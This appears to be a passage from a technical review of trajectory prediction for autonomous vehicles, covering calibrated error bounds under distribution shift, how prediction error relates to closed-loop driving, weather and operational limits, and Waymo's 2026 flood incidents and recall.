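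Under distribution shift, even the average guarantee is lost, because a new error is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking of calibration errors. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) calibrated bounds on nuScenes data from vehicles driving straight and tested them on turning vehicles. Coverage fell to 66.9% against a target of 90%, and a correction for the shift restored it to 90.5%. Similarly, a radius calibrated on dry roads would be too small on snow if errors there were larger, and the method would not detect the problem.

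One remedy is to keep adjusting the bounds. Huang, He and Miao, in *CUQDS*, scale each bound by a factor $q$ and update it after every step:

$$q_t=q_{t-1}+\eta(\bar{E}-\alpha)$$

where $\bar{E}$ is the share of true paths that have fallen outside the bounds so far, $\alpha$ is the share allowed and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If 20% fall outside when only 10% should, the bounds widen. For LaneGCN on the first Argoverse dataset, this raised coverage from 40.2% with fixed bounds to 74.6%, still well short of the 90% target. The researchers attribute the failure of the fixed bounds to distribution shift, but they introduced no particular shift and the data all come from the same two cities, so something else may have contributed. The method also has to wait for the true paths.

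Adaptive methods of this kind guarantee coverage over the long run but not at each moment, according to *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023). That tradeoff is a poor one for rare weather. If it snows on a tenth of days, bounds that hold 93% of the time on dry days and 63% on snowy days still meet a 90% target over the winter.

Another remedy is to allow for a shift in advance. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) uses a result by Barber and colleagues. If the calibration and test distributions differ by at most $\delta$ in total variation, a measure that runs from 0 to 1, raising the calibration rank by $\delta$ preserves the coverage guarantee. For 90% coverage with $\delta = 0.05$, the method uses the 95% rank. At $\delta = 0.1$ the required rank reaches 100%, and the method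 can no longer give a useful bound. Another limitation is that $\delta$ is unknown for a new condition such as a first snowfall. *When Environments Shift* (2026) also builds bounds that allow for a shift, but tests them only in simulation.

A developer with some recordings from bad weather could avoid estimating $\delta$ by calibrating separately for each condition. A 90% bound needs only nine independent errors in principle, though many more would make it more stable. The wet Moscow scenes in Shifts would be more than enough for a bound on wet days. The car would still have to identify the weather correctly, and the bound would again hold only on average across drizzle and heavy snow.

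## What prediction errors mean for driving and for operating limits

A 3 m error bound around a predicted position matters a lot if it overlaps the self-driving car's path, and hardly at all if it lies on the far side of the road. Displacement errors don't capture this difference because they measure only the distance between the predicted and actual positions.

### Equal errors with unequal consequences

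Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 50 km/h, with one car 28 m ahead of it and another alongside in the next lane. The lanes are 3.5 m wide, and each car is 1.8 m wide and in the middle of its lane. If the predictor places the car ahead 1 m too far along its lane, the predicted gap is 29 m instead of 28 m, which makes almost no difference to the planner. If it places the car alongside 1 m too close to the self-driving car, that car's predicted outline crosses the lane line, and the predicted space between the two cars shrinks from 1.7 m to 0.7 m. The planner may then brake or swerve to avoid a lane change that isn't happening.

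Both forecasts are off by 1 m, so neither counts as a miss under Argoverse 2's 2 m limit. The opposite sideways error can be more dangerous. If the car alongside is changing lanes but its predicted path stays in its current lane, the planner won't make room for it.

Standard measures also give every road user the same weight. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) gives the example of a pedestrian ahead of the car and one behind it, whose forecasts count equally. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) instead calculates how strongly the planner's cost responds to a small change in each forecast. The cost combines distance from the goal, control effort and closeness to the other vehicle. In a head-on scene, two forecasts had identical displacement errors, but this sensitivity was 0.90 for the one that veered into the self-driving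 car's path and 0.21 for the one that veered away.

*Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (2021) turns the sensitivity into a weight on the error:

$$f=1+\max(0,\;g_{\text{forecast}}-g_{\text{true}})$$

The sensitivity to the true path, $g_{\text{true}}$, was 0.57, so the weights are 1.33 for the dangerous forecast and 1 for the other. The paper reports this as a 25% higher error, but 1.33 is 33% higher than 1. The difference is 25% of the larger weight.

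In bad weather, the same prediction error can be harmless or dangerous depending on where the other car is. In the earlier example of two cars braking for a red light, a predictor trained on dry roads might forecast a five-second path for the car on snow that is 17 m too short. If that car is ahead in the same lane, the planner will brake earlier than necessary. If it is approaching from a side road, the planner may steer its own vehicle into the junction because the forecast shows the other car stopping at the line.

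### Prediction error and driving in a simulator

Most of the errors reported so far come from open-loop testing, which compares forecasts with a recording. In closed-loop testing, the system drives a car, usually in a simulator, so its errors change what happens next. If a false forecast makes the car brake, the car behind brakes too, and the scene no longer matches any recording.

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, compared the two kinds of test. They trained predictors on simulated traffic, then used eight of them, each with two planners, to guide a car through 50 scenarios. The driving score averages safety, speed and comfort. The safety part counts moments when the car came within 1 m of another road user, because collisions were rare.

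Average error on the recorded scenes had no significant correlation with the driving score. With the more sophisticated planner, DESPOT, larger errors even tended to accompany better driving. Error measured while the car was driving was a much better guide to the driving score. Tran and colleagues conclude that the change in traffic caused by the car's own behaviour accounts for 77% of the mismatch between recorded-scene error and driving score with the simpler planner, and 70% with DESPOT. These percentages can't be read as shares of a total, because the same method attributes 70% of the simpler planner's mismatch to scoring several predicted paths instead of one, which would bring its total to 147%.

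Computing time also affected driving scores. The table gives the scores with DESPOT when the simulation ran in real time and when it allowed 10 or 30 times as long for the calculations.

| Predictor | Time per forecast | Real time | 10 times as long | 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
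| LSTM | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

A method that makes predictions more robust but slower, such as running five networks instead of one, could therefore make driving worse. Faster hardware would reduce this problem. The ranking may also differ in real traffic, because the simulator supplied perfect perception and its vehicles may be easier to predict than human drivers.

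*Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele et al., 2026) tested MTR, AutoBot and Wayformer with the same planner in 9,059 nuScenes scenarios. More accurate predictions went with slightly worse driving (correlations of −0.34 to −0.42). But each correlation compares different scenes for the same predictor, so it doesn't mean that a less accurate predictor would improve driving. For example, fast, free-flowing traffic could lead to both a large error in metres and a good driving score.

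Da and colleagues propose a measure that emphasises accuracy in simple scenes and the spread of the predicted paths in critical ones. Its correlation with driving was positive but weak, at 0.18 to 0.27. Spread alone was unreliable, as its correlation with driving was 0.61 for AutoBot but −0.59 for the other two predictors.

Prediction accuracy may be a better guide to driving performance when the models share a design. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Waymo's scaling study, closed-loop failures fell along with open-loop loss within one family of models, but that the relationship doesn't hold between designs. None of these studies provides a way to convert metres of error into collisions, so SWIFT's 15% larger prediction error in snow doesn't imply 15% more crashes.

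### Scoring the planner's own path

Researchers also use displacement error to score planners, by comparing the planner's path with the one a human drove. This task differs from forecasting other vehicles, and a planner can drive safely without following the human's path.

Wang and colleagues collected published results for seven planners and found no significant link between this error and closed-loop driving performance. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, but the seven pairs of figures they list give −0.14. With so few planners, either value could be due to chance.

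A safety-based open-loop score did much better. It combines avoiding at-fault collisions ($NC$), staying on the drivable area ($DAC$), time to collision ($TTC$), comfort ($C$) and progress ($EP$):

$$\text{score}=NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,TTC+2\,C+5\,EP}{12}$$

Across eight planners, its rank correlation with closed-loop driving was 0.90. The correlation was 0.83 for the progress score alone and 0.45 for the collision-avoidance score. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth in the simulator. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but they also report that the rules used for these eight planners score speed separately. Another version of the test multiplies the driving score by 0.70 each time the car is too slow. That penalty would be inappropriate on snow, where slowing down is often the right decision.

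### Shift & Drift

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, July 2026) tested how well planners perform in new cities and when the car's controls are disturbed. It converted drone recordings from four German cities and San Francisco into 1,182 scenarios for the nuPlan simulator. The learned planners had been trained on nuPlan data from North America and Singapore, with no further training.

The table gives scores out of 100 for safety, rule-following, progress and comfort. Imitation planners learn to copy recorded driving, while CaRL learned by trial and error in a simulator. Other road users repeat their recorded movements in these tests.

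| Planner | Method | Familiar cities | New cities | Familiar cities, strongest drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Trial and error | 93.9 | 72.6 | 87.1 |
| PDM-Closed | Fixed rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 70.5 |
| PLUTO | Imitation plus rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 63.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 52.9 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 42.7 |

The planners failed in different ways. In the new cities, PDM-Closed and CaRL both avoided at-fault collisions in 89% of scenarios, but PDM-Closed made only 50% of the human driver's progress, while CaRL made 83%. Diffusion Planner avoided at-fault collisions in 79% of scenarios.

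Road layout is only one possible cause of the lower scores. The new scenes also have many more pedestrians and cyclists, and driving habits differ. Canevaro and colleagues leave separating these causes to future work. The averages also depend heavily on Sindelfingen, which supplies 41% of the scenarios. PLUTO scored 11.9 there and 45.6–62.0 in the other cities. In the table, PLUTO and Diffusion Planner are almost level, but if each city counted equally, PLUTO would average 46.9 and Diffusion Planner 33.1.

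Scores also depended on whether the other simulated vehicles could react to the planner. When they could, PLUTO's score in the new cities rose from 36.7 to 63.0, while CaRL's fell slightly to 70.3. The researchers had also relaxed some scoring limits for these cities, because the recorded human drivers would otherwise have scored only about 65. For example, a car could go 3 m outside the drivable area, instead of 0.3 m, before it counted as a violation. The fall in scores in the new cities might have been larger under the original limits.

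For the drift test, the researchers added an error $x$ to the planner's acceleration and steering commands:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\theta x_k\,\Delta t+\sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\varepsilon_k$$

Here $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise, $\Delta t$ is the time step, $\sigma$ sets the strength, and $\theta$ is 2 per second, so an error fades over about half a second. At the strongest setting, the typical acceleration error is about 0.75 m/s². Independent errors twice that size did less harm to every planner, probably because they partly cancel out from one step to the next.

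This test resembles driving on ice in that the car doesn't follow its commands exactly, but it doesn't reduce the tyres' grip. The benchmark also doesn't vary rain, snow or darkness. It scores the self-driving car's own driving, so its results can't show which model best forecasts other vehicles.

### Responses to poor conditions

An operational design domain is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to operate. It might include city streets in light rain but exclude snow and motorways. When conditions worsen, a vehicle can slow down, leave longer gaps, request remote help or stop, and its operator can suspend the service.

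On snow, a self-driving car needs forecasts that reach further ahead in time, even if it slows down enough to stop in the same distance as on a dry road. Suppose the car takes half a second to react and then brakes as hard as friction allows. From 50 km/h on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, it stops in 21 m and 2.5 seconds. On snow with a coefficient of 0.2, it has to drive at 29 km/h to stop in the same distance, and stopping takes 4.7 seconds. The planner therefore depends on forecasts further ahead, which usually have larger errors. At 50 km/h on snow, stopping would take 7.6 seconds, longer than the forecasts in most of the datasets described earlier.

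A longer gap leaves more room for a wrong forecast. At 50 km/h, an error of 3 m along the lane takes up about a fifth of a one-second gap but only a tenth of a two-second gap. Adding distance also disrupts driving little if the alarm is false. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of familiar forecasts and the predictor makes ten forecasts a second, each nearby vehicle will trigger a false warning every two seconds on average, too often for the car to stop each time and still be useful.

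Remote helpers can advise a car that can't resolve a situation, but bad weather affects many cars at once. In a fleet of 600 cars, one minute of help per car per hour would keep ten people busy. If a storm raised that to ten minutes, the operator would need 100 people. A car that stops while it waits may be safe but block traffic or emergency vehicles. Suspending the service before a storm avoids this but leaves passengers without it.

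### Waymo's preparations for snow

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) reported that the company had driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions, in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. Its system can distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and it adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when it detects low traction. Heating and cleaning systems keep the sensors clear, and cars share information about conditions with the rest of the local fleet.

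Most published predictors don't take an estimate of the road surface as input. Waymo describes using one to control its own cars, but doesn't specify whether it also changes the forecasts for other vehicles. The company also planned to set clear guidelines, based on local conditions, for when its cars operate.

The post describes testing and plans, not a passenger service in snow. A year later, *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?* (Hughes, 2026) reported that experts think the problems of snow can be solved but will take more training data and time. Neither account shows whether Waymo was carrying passengers in snow without a driver by December 2026.

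### Floods in San Antonio and San Francisco

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water but continued at reduced speed, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The Next Web (2026) reports that the incident happened in San Antonio and that nobody was hurt.

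Waymo recalled the driving system in 3,791 vehicles. While it worked on a permanent remedy, it narrowed the system's "approved scope of operation" (in effect, its operational design domain) with weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when flood risk was high.

On 18 November, Waymo cars in San Francisco caused problems by stopping. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, reported that one car stopped in front of floodwater and blocked one of the street's few passable lanes. A passenger elsewhere in the city wrote that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half, and that he could no longer reach support. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, also reported that several cars had caused traffic jams.

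Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026). By then, cars were already stuck. The following week, Waymo paused its Bay Area service in advance, from 4 a.m. on 23 November, because of forecasts of severe storms and exceptionally high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). City officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel.

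None of these accounts attributes the incidents to trajectory prediction. In San Antonio, the car detected the water but didn't stop, and even a perfect forecast of the surrounding traffic would not have shown whether the road was passable.

### What regulators require

The recall documents show that once a company has identified a safety defect, US federal rules require it to describe the defect, the risk and the remedy. In NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter sent in May, the regulator told Waymo to amend its report to describe the permanent remedy and required eight quarterly progress reports followed by three annual ones.

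These documents set no weather test that a vehicle must pass before carrying passengers, and no rainfall or water depth at which Waymo must stop its service. They also don't require Waymo to publish its prediction errors in rain or snow.

Regulators can also restrict where a company operates. In November 2026, California temporarily barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, regardless of weather, after incidents that included three cars entering an active construction zone, ABC News reported.
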